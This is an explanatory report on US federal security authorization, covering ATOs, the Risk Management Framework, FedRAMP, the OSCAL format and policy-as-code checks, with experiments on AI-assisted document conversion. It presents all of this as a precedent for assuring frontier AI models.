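# Compliance-as-code and continuous authorization in cybersecurity as a precedent for frontier AI assurance

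## How US government systems are approved, and why approval became continuous

Compliance-as-code is the practice of writing security requirements, and the tests for them, as files that software can read and run. Continuous authorization is approval of a computer system that has no expiry date and holds for as long as monitoring shows that the risk stays within agreed limits. US government agencies have spent about fifteen years moving towards both, away from an older routine in which an official read a thick set of documents every few years. Their experience is relevant to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, because developers of those models also need to show that a product is safe enough to run, and they keep changing it afterwards.

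The approval is called an authority to operate, or ATO. A US federal agency may not run an information system, whether a payroll database or the software in a drone, until a named senior official has accepted in writing the risk of running it. Under the formal definition in NIST's *authorization to operate* glossary entry, taken from a 2016 White House circular, the official accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organizations and the nation, based on an agreed set of controls. A control is one security requirement, for example that administrators log in with more than a password. Because an ATO is a decision about risk, an official can properly sign one for a system with known security flaws.

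### The person who signs

The authorizing official grants an ATO and answers for it. A guide for agencies from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021), which writes the federal standards, sets out the limits of the role. Only the authorizing official can accept risk. A representative may do all the other work but may not sign. A system's owner cannot also be its authorizing official, because that would be a conflict of interest. The official can attach conditions to the approval, and can rescind it if monitoring finds an unacceptable rise in risk or if the owner violates policy or the conditions. If the official denies authorization to a system already in use, all activity on it stops.

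Carroll (2026) explains in *Outpaced*, a study of military software approval for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, that outside contractors may carry out the assessment, but only the government can accept the risk. One authorizing official, often a general or a civilian of similar rank, may be responsible for hundreds of systems with the help of a handful of staff. An authorization to operate (ATO) covers a particular use, so if different people want the same software for a different mission, they currently need a separate ATO.

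### From requirements to a signature

To get the signature, a system goes through the Risk Management Framework. NIST developed the framework so that agencies could comply with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act, which requires each of them to run a security program. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) lists seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor. Carroll illustrates what each step is like in practice with an invented but realistic case, in which a program manager wants to field a commercial drone swarm for several military services.

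Before the first step, Carroll's manager has to find an authorizing official with authority over the swarm and room in the queue. This takes months of asking around because there is no directory of these officials. To prepare, the manager then has to learn what the official expects, which takes weeks or months of applying for access to internal portals. Next, the manager categorizes the system by rating the harm that would follow if its information leaked, became corrupted or became unavailable. The rating determines how demanding the security requirements will be. The guidance leaves room for interpretation, and the manager chooses the stricter of two levels even for a development environment, because moving up later would cost more than starting high.

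Next the manager selects controls from NIST's catalog, Special Publication (SP) 800-53, which holds more than 1,000. Several hundred usually apply to a military system. In Carroll's case the official insists on all of them before signing, fearing that the program will do no further security work once it is approved. The security plan, the first of four documents that matter throughout the process, lists the selected controls and describes the system and how it meets, or will meet, each one. The contractor then implements the controls, updates the plan to match what it built, and gathers evidence such as scan results and access policies.

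The other three documents come out of the assessment. According to *NIST Risk Management Framework (RMF) Overview* (Pillitteri, 2023), an assessor first writes an assessment plan covering which controls to test and how. After the tests, the assessor writes an assessment report on whether the controls are in place, work as intended and produce the result the agency wanted. Some faults are fixed immediately, and the rest go into the plan of action and milestones (POA&M), a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The assessor in Carroll's story has one to two weeks for this and has never dealt with an AI-enabled system, so the engineers spend most of the following month translating.

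The system's owner combines the security plan, the assessment report, the POA&M and sometimes a summary into an authorization package. The authorizing official then decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable given what the agency needs the system to do. The drone swarm's package waits for months, comes back because a document is missing, and waits again. The swarm then receives an ATO for one year, because nobody has guaranteed the program's funding for longer. Monitoring then begins and in principle continues for the life of the system.

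### What FedRAMP adds for cloud services

A cloud service may have hundreds of agencies as customers, and under the ordinary process each would assess it separately. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the White House set up in 2011, assesses the service once and shares the results. Each agency's own official still signs an ATO, but *Modernizing the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP)* (Young, 2024) requires the agency to presume that the shared assessment is adequate unless it can show a need for more or finds the package seriously deficient. The assessor is an accredited private firm, usually paid by the cloud provider. Providers can take either of two paths. On the older one, Rev5 (named after the fifth revision of SP 800-53), the provider writes documents describing how it meets each control, and the assessor checks them. The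 newer path, 20x, was announced in March 2025 and has since had two rounds of pilots, according to FedRAMP's *Timeline*. On this path, the provider demonstrates a set of security outcomes, and keeps demonstrating them with automated checks on the live system. In May 2026, FedRAMP renamed an "authorization" a "certification" and replaced the Low, Moderate and High levels with Classes B, C and D, adding a new entry level, Class A, beneath them.

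### Why periodic review fell behind

An authorization package describes a system roughly as it was when the assessor examined it. Federal policy long treated that description as valid for three years. The White House dropped the rule in July 2016, when it revised Circular A-130, its main policy on federal information systems. Federal News Network's *Cyber checklist is dead, long-live the new A-130* reported the change as the end of an era. Carroll finds that authorizing officials still default to authorizations to operate (ATOs) of one to three years and return to a system only when its ATO expires.

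Software development has meanwhile sped up. In FedTech's *Department of Defense Seeks Speedy Software Development for Maximum Readiness* (2025), Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, contrasts a development cycle of three to five years under the traditional ATO with several releases a day under a continuous one. Chaillan championed the continuous approach inside the Air Force, so he may overstate the contrast a little. But even a team that releases only once each working day ships around 750 versions in three years, and an assessor who reviews the system once in that time examines only one of them.

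The most quoted figures on cost and delay come from the *Continuous Authorization to Operate (cATO) Implementation Playbook*, a 2025 guide from a working group of agency staff and security companies at the Advanced Technology Academic Research Center (ATARC). It says an initial ATO takes 6 to 36 months, and that getting and keeping one sometimes costs more than $1.5 million per system. The playbook gives no source for either figure, and several companies in the group sell tools for automating compliance.

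Better data may not exist. Carroll searched public and internal government repositories for baseline timelines and found none, either for the whole process or for any single stage. People also disagree about when the process starts: program managers count from the contract award, and authorizing officials count from the day they receive a complete package. The closest thing to a check is one cybersecurity firm's survey of 20 of its own projects, where timelines ran up to 36 months. That matches the top of ATARC's range but doesn't show how long approval typically takes. The range of 6 to 36 months therefore seems believable, but the $1.5 million figure is closer to an anecdote.

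These figures measure the wait for a first ATO, yet they are usually used to introduce continuous authorization as the remedy. A system can move to continuous authorization only after it has an ATO, as the ATARC playbook itself requires. Carroll makes the related point that nearly all of reformers' "ATO in a day" stories concern programs that already had an approval, a relationship with an official and a good deal of automation. For a newcomer, Carroll's rough timeline, pieced together from practitioners' accounts, puts a disproportionate share of the delay in the first half of the process, before any assessor arrives, and continuous authorization does little to shorten that part.

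It can address the damage that each new round of review does to a running system. According to ATARC, teams often have to freeze updates and patches unless a critical vulnerability turns up, so that the documents stay accurate during an ATO, and many systems are out of date by the time the ATO is signed. Carroll quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known faults were waiting for approval. An Amazon Web Services employee told Carroll that slow approvals keep the company from offering its more secure designs to government customers. These accounts come from people with a grievance, and nobody has measured how common such cases are, but it is clear enough how a process meant for security can hold back security fixes.

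### How the continuous idea developed

The alternative is older than the recent complaints suggest. Ross, in *Guide for Applying the Risk Management Framework to Federal Information Systems*, was already promoting near real-time risk management and ongoing authorization in 2010. NIST followed in 2011 with SP 800-137, on continuous monitoring, which it defined as maintaining an ongoing awareness of security, vulnerabilities and threats in support of decisions about risk. Under that publication an agency

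- decides on a strategy that fits its tolerance for risk,
- sets metrics, and a checking frequency for each control,
- collects the data, automatically where it can,
- analyzes and reports what it finds,
- responds, by fixing a problem, accepting it or otherwise dealing with it, and
- revises the monitoring program in the light of experience.

"Continuous" here means often enough to support a decision. *Supplemental Guidance on Ongoing Authorization* (Dempsey, Ross and Stine, 2014) points out that data is collected at discrete intervals, even when collection is frequent.

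Monitoring alone doesn't change a system's approval. The guidance by Dempsey and colleagues, which the White House had ordered from NIST, links the two. A system qualifies for ongoing authorization if it has an initial ATO that followed a complete review of its controls, and if the agency's monitoring program covers every control with enough rigor and at a suitable frequency. The authorizing official then signs a new decision document that removes the old termination date. After that, the official reviews fresh evidence on a schedule and decides each time whether the risk is still acceptable. If an event pushes the risk above the agreed tolerance, the system undergoes another full or targeted review.

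Dempsey and colleagues expected people to do some of this work. Where automated tools produce too little evidence for a control, or none, people have to check it by hand at the set frequency. For systems whose failure would do moderate or high harm, someone independent of the system's builders and operators has to produce or analyze the evidence. The Defense Department later built its own, stricter version, called continuous authorization to operate (cATO).

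After the three-year requirement was dropped in 2016, the 2018 revision of the Risk Management Framework relied more heavily on continuous monitoring, according to NIST's (2021) guide to the monitoring step, but practice changed much less. Frank Reeder, a 22-year veteran of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), had warned Federal News Network in 2016 that auditors might keep demanding every item in SP 800-53, which Reeder likened to complying with an encyclopedia. Ten years later, Carroll ranks continuous monitoring among the least consistently executed parts of the framework. Much of the work is manual and competes for the same few staff who process new approvals, so agencies still lacked the means to approve systems continuously long after the rules allowed it.

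In December 2022, the FedRAMP Authorization Act wrote the federal program for approving cloud services into law and required OMB to issue new guidance for it. Young, OMB's director, signed that guidance, memorandum M-24-15, in July 2024, replacing the program's founding memo of 2011. Under the new memo, FedRAMP should receive security documents and monitoring results as machine-readable data where feasible, in NIST's OSCAL format or a successor. FedRAMP should also focus on monitoring how a provider makes changes rather than ruling on each change, so that providers can ship fixes without asking first. In return, approval becomes conditional, and agencies must presume a service's assessment adequate only while its provider keeps meeting the monitoring requirements.

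### The same difficulty in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI models also publish assurance documents. In a safety framework, a company states in advance which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what safeguards it will apply if a model has them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have one. A system card reports, usually at release, what the tests on a particular model found. A safety case is more ambitious. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers in fields such as nuclear power and rail used safety cases long before anyone proposed them for AI. The evidence in a system card or safety case comes from the model as it was when tested. Developers then train the model further, rewrite its instructions, adjust the filters around it and connect it to new tools, and any of these can change how it behaves. After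 a few months of such changes, a reader of the system card is in roughly the same position as an authorizing official with an assessment report from several hundred releases ago.

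## Writing security requirements as data: the OSCAL format

The package that reaches an authorizing official consists mostly of Word documents and spreadsheets. To check whether the security plan covers every required control, or whether a fault the assessor found was added to the list of repairs, the official has to go through the files by hand. In 2021, NIST released the first full version of the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). It is a format for writing the same documents as data that software can search.

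### Seven models in three layers

A "model" in OSCAL is a type of document with a fixed structure. *Charting the Course for NIST OSCAL* (Iorga and Nguyen, 2025), a draft NIST white paper (CSWP 53), lists seven released models in three layers.

| Layer | Model | What a file of this type holds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Control | Catalog | A full set of requirements, such as SP 800-53, with blanks for the values that each organization sets itself |
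| Control | Profile | A selection of controls from one or more catalogs, with some or all of the blanks filled in |
| Implementation | Component definition | A description of how one product can meet particular controls |
| Implementation | System security plan | A description of one system and of how it meets each selected control |
| Assessment | Assessment plan | What the assessor will test, and how |
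| Assessment | Assessment results | What the assessor observed and concluded |
| Assessment | Plan of action and milestones (POA&M) | Known weaknesses, with dates for fixing them |

The security plan and the three assessment models correspond to the four documents that the Risk Management Framework already uses. The catalog, profile and component definition mainly reduce repetition. NIST publishes SP 800-53 as an OSCAL catalog, so a security plan can refer to a control by its identifier instead of copying its text. A vendor can describe once how its product meets a control, and every customer can reuse the description. The files can be in XML, JSON or YAML, which are common text formats for structured data, and software can convert between them without losing information.

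Some counts of the models may be higher because NIST had two more in development at the end of 2025. A control mapping model will record which requirements in one catalog correspond to which in another, so that a company can reuse its evidence for a second standard with the same requirement. A shared responsibility model is meant to show which part of a control a cloud provider is responsible for and which part its customer is. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reported that NIST was preparing a second prototype of the mapping model and a patch to OSCAL. The patch is probably version 1.1.4. MeriTalk calls it 1.4, but it also gives the previous release as 1.3, and developers were still using 1.1.3 in 2026.

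### One control, from catalog to open finding

Control AC-7 in SP 800-53 counters password guessing by requiring a limit on a user's failed logins within a set period. NIST lets each organization choose both the number and the period. The YAML fragment below follows AC-7 through five files for an invented system. It omits most of the required fields and uses short labels such as "find-1" where a real file has a long random identifier.

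```yaml
# 1. Catalog
id: ac-7
title: Unsuccessful Logon Attempts
params:
  - {id: ac-07_odp.01, label: number}
  - {id: ac-07_odp.02, label: time period}

# 2. Profile
set-parameters:
  - {param-id: ac-07_odp.01, values: ["3"]}
  - {param-id: ac-07_odp.02, values: ["15 minutes"]}

# 3. System security plan
control-id: ac-7
statements:
  - statement-id: ac-7_smt.a
    by-components:
      - component-uuid: login-service
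        description: Refuses logins after 3 failures in 15 minutes.
        implementation-status: {state: implemented}

# 4. Assessment results
observations:
  - uuid: obs-1
    methods: [TEST]
    description: Login still possible after 10 wrong passwords.
    collected: 2026-11-03T10:15:00Z
findings:
  - uuid: find-1
    target:
      type: statement-id
      target-id: ac-7_smt.a
      status: {state: not-satisfied}
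    related-observations: [{observation-uuid: obs-1}]

# 5. POA&M
poam-items:
  - title: Login service does not limit attempts
    related-findings: [{finding-uuid: find-1}]
    related-risks: [{risk-uuid: risk-1}]
risks:
  - {uuid: risk-1, status: open, deadline: 2026-12-03T00:00:00Z}
```

The two "params" in the catalog are the blanks, and the profile fills them with three attempts and 15 minutes. In the security plan, the system's owner assigns the control to one component, the login service, and marks the control as implemented. The assessor then enters ten wrong passwords and can still log in. In the results, the assessor records what happened as an observation and their judgment as a finding against the same paragraph of AC-7 that the plan describes. Finally, the owner opens a POA&M item that links to the finding and is due in one month.

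### What software can check

Because the files refer to each other by identifier, a program can follow these links and report where one is missing. For AC-7 it could report that

- the profile includes the control but the plan has no implementation statement for it,
- nobody has filled in the number of attempts or the period,
- the plan credits a component that is missing from the system's inventory,
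- a finding of "not-satisfied" has no POA&M item, or
- the deadline has passed and the risk is still open.

FedRAMP (2022) divided the checking of OSCAL files into levels. A file first has to be well-formed. In XML, for example, every opening tag needs a closing one. The file then has to fit NIST's schema, which formally describes the fields that each model requires and allows. Most of the faults in the list above would pass both levels, since a schema describes only the shape of a single file. Catching them takes further rules about content, and FedRAMP wrote its own set to automate as much as possible of a review that its staff did by hand. According to ExecutiveGov (2022), FedRAMP released the first of these rules in August 2021 so that providers and assessors could test a package for gaps before submitting it.

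An OSCAL file can record that someone tested the login service, by what method and when, but other tools have to run the test. If the assessor in the example had skipped the test and entered "satisfied", the file would still be valid OSCAL. A plan that described a login limit nobody had ever switched on would also be valid. This problem is older than OSCAL. FedRAMP recounts that NIST reviewed security plans from across the government in 1990 and could not tell whether agencies used them for planning or had only produced them because someone asked. Converting such a plan into data makes it easier to search but does not change its accuracy.

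### Who has used it

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sent FedRAMP the first OSCAL security plan from a cloud provider in 2022. It hoped to cut the paperwork behind an ATO, a process that AWS estimates can take a company 4,200 working hours. The conversion was awkward. In a talk about the plan, AWS (2022) said that four organizations inside the company contributed to it, that appendices had to go in as separate files, and that some required facts make little sense for a provider of its size, such as the number of users on the cloud at any one time.

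The Department of Veterans Affairs later became the first federal agency to submit a plan, MeriTalk reported. Its security team worked through the existing Word document section by section and generated an identifier for each component. The department said the format could eventually help it finish the whole risk management process in as little as one day, instead of more than a year. The pilot covered only one document, and Carroll's findings about "ATO in a day" stories give some reason to discount that hope.

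No total of OSCAL submissions for all years seems to be public. In 2025, FedRAMP processed more than 100 Rev5 authorizations and received no submissions in OSCAL, although it had offered OSCAL templates for the security plan, assessment plan, assessment report and POA&M. None of the formal participants in the first 20x pilot used OSCAL either. I put more weight on the pilot, because its participants had to submit machine-readable material anyway and still chose other formats. Reluctance to give up Word therefore can't be the whole explanation for why providers didn't use OSCAL.

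The OSCAL Foundation, an industry consortium founded in January 2025, collected feedback on the format from providers and agencies. Its report, *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), says they found OSCAL technically viable but too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools. They valued its flexibility but complained that it creates ambiguity. If two providers can describe the same arrangement in two valid ways, a program written for one description may not be able to process the other. Adoption also faced what FedRAMP calls a chicken-and-egg problem. Agencies had no OSCAL packages to read, so they had little use for tools that read them, and providers had no readers to produce packages for.

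Other countries have taken up the format too. Iorga and Nguyen list the governments of Australia and Singapore among its supporters, along with IBM, Google and AWS. In *Software Security Mapping Framework*, Lee, Dong and colleagues (2025), from Australia's national science agency and Google, started from Australia's Information Security Manual, which they considered too abstract for software teams to act on. They linked 131 security requirements to more than 400 concrete steps and published the result as an OSCAL catalog. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security built the new version of its national standard, Grundschutz++, on OSCAL and released the first catalogs in September 2025. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *From Legacy Documentation to OSCAL*, describe these catalogs as a preview without formal certification status and expect the final version by the end of 2026.

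The Australian and German examples are catalogs, which one organization writes once. FedRAMP was asking hundreds of companies to write security plans and keep them current, which is much more work.

### A mandate that shrank

FedRAMP's *M-24-15 Section IX. Implementation* lists two deadlines that White House memorandum M-24-15 set for the switch to machine-readable documents. The General Services Administration, which runs FedRAMP, had until January 25, 2026 to start receiving them. Agencies had until July 25, 2026 to make sure their compliance tools could read and write OSCAL or its successor. Neither deadline applied to the cloud providers, who write the packages.

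FedRAMP tried to close that gap in January 2026 with a proposal called RFC-0024, which covered only the older Rev5 path. From September 30, 2026, FedRAMP would have required all new packages to use an approved machine-readable format, with no grace period. Existing providers would have had to switch at their next annual assessment, and any that hadn't complied by September 30, 2027 would have lost their certification. The approved formats would have included OSCAL and any public format that five or more certified providers agreed to use and maintain. FedRAMP would have dropped any format, including OSCAL, that no provider adopted within a year.

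The proposal also encouraged providers to replace written descriptions with what FedRAMP calls deterministic telemetry, which is data that comes straight from the system and anyone could reproduce. Text from a generative AI model explicitly does not qualify. Hand-made diagrams would have carried a warning that they were "artisanal artifacts" and might be unreliable.

FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) reports that a significant majority of comments expressed deep concern about the complexity of converting materials that providers had maintained by hand for years, and that nearly all asked for more time. In March, FedRAMP narrowed the requirement so that it expected comprehensive machine-readable data only for Class D, the highest level, starting in May 2027 for new submissions and November 2027 for services already certified. The other classes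 could supply most of their material as semi-structured text, though no longer in Word or Excel. FedRAMP also declined to build conversion tools, which it said would take several years and at least three to five times its budget. It left templates and tools to industry groups such as the OSCAL Foundation.

The final rules came out on June 24, 2026, with a set of data formats that FedRAMP had written itself. Where a rule comes with a schema, FedRAMP (2026) requires a JSON file that fits it. OSCAL files can also be JSON, so the change is in how the data is structured. The main file is the security decision record, in which a provider documents how it meets each requirement. Other schemas include those for incident reports, notices of significant changes and quarterly reports, none of which has a model in OSCAL. FedRAMP's stated reason for the design is that the schemas should be "lightweight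 and flexible", with minimal required structure and room for providers to add to it, which is understandable given the complaints about OSCAL. On the agencies' side, FedRAMP (2026) still requires compliance tools to handle OSCAL as well as JSON.

A lighter schema checks less of a file. FedRAMP (2026) requires only two top-level entries in its schema for the security decision record: a link to the package overview and the list of requirements. FedRAMP's *JSON Schema Validator*, a web page for testing files, accepts any extra fields a provider includes. Each provider can therefore structure this information in its own way, and an agency that wants to compare two services with software may face the same ambiguity that people disliked in OSCAL.

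FedRAMP now also has to maintain the schemas. Its *Changelog* (2026) records that it corrected two misspelled field names in the security decision record a week after the launch, then changed many more names in the schemas a day later. Any program written to the old names would have stopped finding those fields. FedRAMP's *Which materials must be machine-readable?* makes clear that the JSON supplements human-readable documents, so two versions of the same facts have to be kept consistent. FedRAMP's *How should we test JSON before submission?* tells providers to confirm that the two don't conflict.

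### Converting old documents with AI

More than 500 cloud services hold Rev5 certifications, many backed by years of written material. An obvious shortcut is to have a language model do the conversion. Muth and Margraf, of the Freie Universität Berlin, tried this in two experiments in 2026, both based on the German standard.

In the first, they wrote a description of an imaginary water utility with realistic equipment and gave it to a chain of AI agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. The model first extracted a list of the hardware and software. Ordinary programs then looked up each item's known vulnerabilities in public databases, and the chain wrote an OSCAL security plan and assessment report. Because the lookups went to real databases, the chain never made up a vulnerability. However, in each of five runs, it listed seven correct items and one it had made up, a generic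 "Windows" machine of unknown version.

The 12.5% error rate that Muth and Margraf report comes from one mistake repeated five times. The phantom machine brought in 55 vulnerabilities, and 30 that belonged to it alone ended up in the final report, about 8.5% of the total. The overall error rate was higher, since about a quarter of the vulnerabilities the chain found were not on the researchers' own reference list. All five reports still passed NIST's schema check. Muth and Margraf take this as confirmation that the files are ready for an audit, which seems too generous for a report with 30 entries about a machine that doesn't exist. More soundly, they advise having someone who knows the plant review the equipment list before the rest of the chain runs.

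The second experiment in *Reverse Engineering Compliance* (Muth and Margraf, 2026) started from an existing security document. Such documents are often outdated, and a faithful conversion would preserve their errors. The researchers used a 69-page sample that the German security office publishes for a fictional company. A model extracted the company's assets and the connections between them, and an ordinary program compared the result with a reference list of 134 assets that the researchers had built from the company's other records. They tested Gemma 4, an open-weight model that an organization can run on its own computers, against the commercial model Claude Opus 4.7. In the "generic" setting, the model received only broad categories, such as "IT system" or "room". In the "guided" setting, it also received the reference list. The "enforced" setting added a filter that deleted anything not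 on the list.

| Setting | Gemma 4: assets found | Gemma 4: extra assets | Opus 4.7: assets found | Opus 4.7: extra assets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generic | 95 | 133 | 120 | 0 |
| Guided | 132 | 172 | 118 | 4 |
| Enforced | 123 | 0 | 130 | 0 |

Gemma's near-perfect 132 in the guided setting is less impressive given how it handled missing assets. When the researchers deleted 20 assets from the document, guided Gemma failed to report 16 of them as missing, and in 12 of those cases it had copied the deleted asset back in from the reference list. Opus, the stronger model, had trouble detecting false connections. When the researchers falsified 20 connections, Opus scored 0.71 in the guided setting and about 0.1 or less in the other two, on a scale where 1 means catching every false connection without a false alarm. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences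 in these numbers mean little, and newer models may well do better.

Muth and Margraf used the enforced setting for the export to OSCAL because it produces no phantom assets. But the same filter would delete a real server missing from the reference list, and a security review is supposed to find such servers. The filter also didn't prevent duplicates. The plan from Gemma's output is valid OSCAL, but it contains 222 components for 123 actual assets.

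## Turning requirements into checks that run on the live system

An OSCAL file can record that an assessor tried ten wrong passwords on a login service. To run the same test every few days, somebody has to write it as a program and connect it to the running system. Engineers call this work compliance-as-code or policy-as-code, and they disagree about the boundary between the two.

*Understanding Everything as Code* (Wei, Madhavji and Steinbacher, 2025) compared 128 papers, blogs and company documents and found a reasonably settled meaning only for policy-as-code. It means writing rules in a form that a program called a policy engine can evaluate, usually so that the engine can block a change that breaks one. The rules can come from a regulator or from the company itself, such as a spending limit on rented servers. The paper found no accepted definition of compliance-as-code. Some researchers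 use the term for writing controls in OSCAL. Some practitioners use it for policy-as-code applied to regulations, and others include everything from implementing a control to reporting on it.

Policy engines are one of the tools of compliance-as-code, broadly defined. An engine returns a yes or a no, but compliance work also needs a dated record that ties each result to a requirement, so that an outsider can examine it later.

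Tools for such checks are much older than FedRAMP 20x. NIST published the first specification of its Security Content Automation Protocol (SCAP) in 2009, so that scanners from different vendors could test a computer's settings against the same machine-readable list. InSpec, which the software company Chef released in 2015, let engineers write tests in near-English and run them on servers and cloud accounts. Open Policy Agent, a policy engine that dates from 2016, can apply rules written in a language called Rego to almost any structured data.

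### From a sentence to a rule

Much of a written requirement is useless to a program that checks compliance. *Developing Security Metrics for Automated Compliance Checking* (Kunz, Haas and colleagues, 2026) splits requirements into six parts: who must act, what they must do, the type of resource, the means, the scope and the purpose. Normally, only the resource type and the means go into the automated rule.

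One example comes from C5, a German cloud security standard, which requires "strong encryption and authentication" when customers' data crosses public networks. The rule derived from it applies to any resource that offers encryption in transit, and a resource passes if its protocol is set to an approved value such as TLS, the encryption behind secure websites. The rule doesn't mention public networks. The surrounding software decides which resources to test, so other people can reuse the rule elsewhere. Each rule also carries a version number, because an auditor who doubts an old result needs to know which test produced it. This rule covers only encryption. Authentication would need another rule, and a person would have to read the "procedures" that C5 also mentions.

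A requirement closer to most people's experience is that every administrator account uses phishing-resistant login. A code sent by text message doesn't qualify, since a victim can type it into a fake website and the attacker can use it at once on the real one. A passkey or a hardware security key does, because it only works with the genuine site. A simple version of the check in Rego could look like this:

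```rego
package admin_login

# Login methods that a fake website cannot capture
resistant := {"security_key", "passkey", "smart_card"}

# Data source: the account list from the login service
admins := [a | some a in input.accounts; a.enabled; "admin" in a.roles]

# Rule: list administrators who may log in any other way
failures contains a.name if {
    some a in admins
    some method in a.allowed_methods
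    not method in resistant
}

# Pass condition: there are administrators, and none is on the list
default pass := false
pass if {
    count(admins) > 0
    count(failures) == 0
}
```

A scheduler downloads the current account list, runs the rule and stores the result with the time and the rule's version. If the check fails, it sends a ticket naming the accounts to the team that runs the login service. A provider can also have software switch off the weak login method immediately, but a mistake in the rule could then lock out every administrator.

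The same rule can also run on a configuration file before an engineer deploys it, and block the deployment if the file violates the rule. Policy-as-code usually works this way. The live system still needs its own check, because an administrator may later change the setting by hand.

FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) defines vulnerability detection broadly enough to include checking that everything works as documented. A failed check therefore counts as a vulnerability, just as a software bug does, and comes with a target date for repair. This applies to an administrator with a weak login, an out-of-date statement in the provider's security record, and a breakdown in the checking process itself.

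A broken check is easy to miss. The pass condition above requires at least one administrator because a failed download could otherwise produce an empty list, which would pass because it contains no offenders. The rule still has a similar gap. If the login service renamed the field "allowed_methods", the rule would find no methods to reject, and every administrator would pass. Adding a line that fails any account without a list of methods would fix this. Engineers can look for such gaps by planting a fault, such as a test administrator who can log in with only a password, and confirming that the check fails. FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment* includes, among the questions for outside assessors, whether the check will fail when it should and whether anyone tested that.

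Kunz and colleagues don't claim that every requirement can become a rule, and they suggest keeping hand-collected evidence alongside the automated results. They also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people work to satisfy it. Their method makes rules consistent and reusable, but they have not yet tested how much of a standard the rules cover compared with an ordinary audit. A good score on such rules also doesn't necessarily mean fewer break-ins. Kunz and colleagues cite an older survey in which Verendel reviewed 90 quantitative security models and metrics and concluded that their validity was largely unclear.

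### Key Security Indicators

Writing rules for several hundred controls, each with its own paragraph of explanation, would take a great deal of work. FedRAMP's newer path, 20x, starts from a shorter list. *RFC-0006 20x Phase One Key Security Indicators*, an April 2025 FedRAMP proposal, argued that earlier automation had mostly sped up document production, whereas the FedRAMP Authorization Act calls for automating assessments. The proposal introduced Key Security Indicators (KSIs), short statements of a security outcome that a program could often resolve to true or false.

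Control AC-7, the limit on failed logins from the OSCAL example, shows how a KSI differs from a control. AC-7 prescribes a mechanism and leaves blanks for the numbers. 20x lists it as a related control under two indicators, one of which reads: "Accounts with privileged access are disabled or otherwise secured in response to suspicious activity." This indicator has no blanks to fill in. The provider chooses the method, such as limiting login attempts or using software that recognizes unusual behavior, and has to explain why it achieves the outcome.

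This freedom can make an indicator harder to automate. The 2025 draft unconditionally required providers to enforce phishing-resistant multi-factor authentication (MFA). The current indicator calls for passwordless methods "when feasible, otherwise strong passwords with phishing-resistant MFA", and lists 17 related controls. A program can read which login methods an account allows, but a person has to decide what is feasible. The administrator check above would be one provider's way of measuring part of this indicator, and a competitor could reasonably measure it differently.

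FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) contained 46 indicators in ten themes in early December 2026, five of them labeled "Optional". Older guides give higher numbers. FedRAMP's *20x Phase 2* gives 56 for the Low level and 61 for Moderate, and AWS's *Deep dive into FedRAMP 20x Key Security Indicators* gives 63. FedRAMP cut the list from 60 to 46 in May 2026 but removed little security content. Ten of the 14 dropped indicators were program rules, such as how to share data with agencies, and they still apply as rules. FedRAMP also combined four staff training indicators into one and merged the indicator for phishing-resistant login into the passwordless one. It warned readers not to mistake the short list for a light burden, because more than 150 other rules also apply.

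Many of the 46 indicators need human judgment. AWS sorts them into those that software can check completely, such as limits on network traffic; those that depend on documents and people, such as post-incident reports; and those that need both. The indicator that most clearly needs human judgment is "executive support for achieving the provider's security goals", which a provider has to review and demonstrate. Software could count the meetings at which executives discussed security, but it couldn't determine whether they would delay a profitable launch to fix a flaw.

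The wording of the list also suggests that its "outcomes" are often activities. The word "reviewed" appears in 27 of the 46 indicators, and seven of those require the provider to review the "effectiveness" of something, such as its training or incident procedures. A program can confirm that a review took place on time, but this is much weaker evidence than reading a login setting directly.

The provider records its choices in the security decision record, the main file in the FedRAMP data formats of 2026. For each indicator, FedRAMP's *Security Decision Record* (2026) requires a short summary of what the provider measures and how often. The summary must include verification that the measures demonstrate the indicator and that any automation is either accurate and sufficient or unnecessary, as well as validation that the measures are in place and work. In the login example, verification means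 judging whether the list of allowed methods is a sensible thing to test, and validation means showing that the test runs and gives correct results. A program can do much of the validation, but verification still depends mostly on argument.

Class B providers also have to supply summaries of each metric for the past 30 days and, where the data exists, for up to a year. Class C providers also supply the daily figures. An agency can then see whether a provider that passes today was failing for most of last month.

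### What frequent checking buys

FedRAMP's 2026 rules require a 20x provider to check its machine-based resources, such as servers and their settings, at least every 7 days at Class B and every 3 days at Class C. It must check everything else, including procedures and training, at least every 3 months. For machines at Class A, FedRAMP only recommends a monthly check, and it has not yet set a minimum for 20x services at Class D. On the older Rev5 path, providers must check machines at least monthly at Classes C and D. Providers have been able to adopt the 2026 rules since July of that year and must follow them from December 7, with a grace period until March 7, 2027.

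A short calculation shows what the shorter intervals are worth. Suppose checks run every T days, a fault appears at a random moment, and each run has an independent chance p of catching it. The wait for the first run averages T/2. The number of runs needed averages 1/p, so on average there are 1/p − 1 unsuccessful runs, each of which adds another T. The mean time to discovery is

T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2).

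| Chance that one run catches the fault | Every 3 days | Every 7 days | Every 3 months | Once a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.5 days | 3.5 days | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 0.5 | 4.5 days | 10.5 days | 4.5 months | 18 months |
| 0.1 | 28.5 days | 66.5 days | 28.5 months | 9.5 years |

If each check has the same chance p of finding a fault, checking every 3 days finds it about 120 times sooner than checking once a year. Even a poor check does well if it runs often enough. With p at 1.6%, checking every 3 days finds a fault in about six months on average, the same as a perfect annual review.

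That last result depends heavily on the runs being independent, and sometimes they are. FedRAMP lets providers test a sample of effectively identical machines. If one machine in a large group has a fault and each run tests a random fifth of the group, then p is 0.2 and the mean time to discovery at Class C is 13.5 days.

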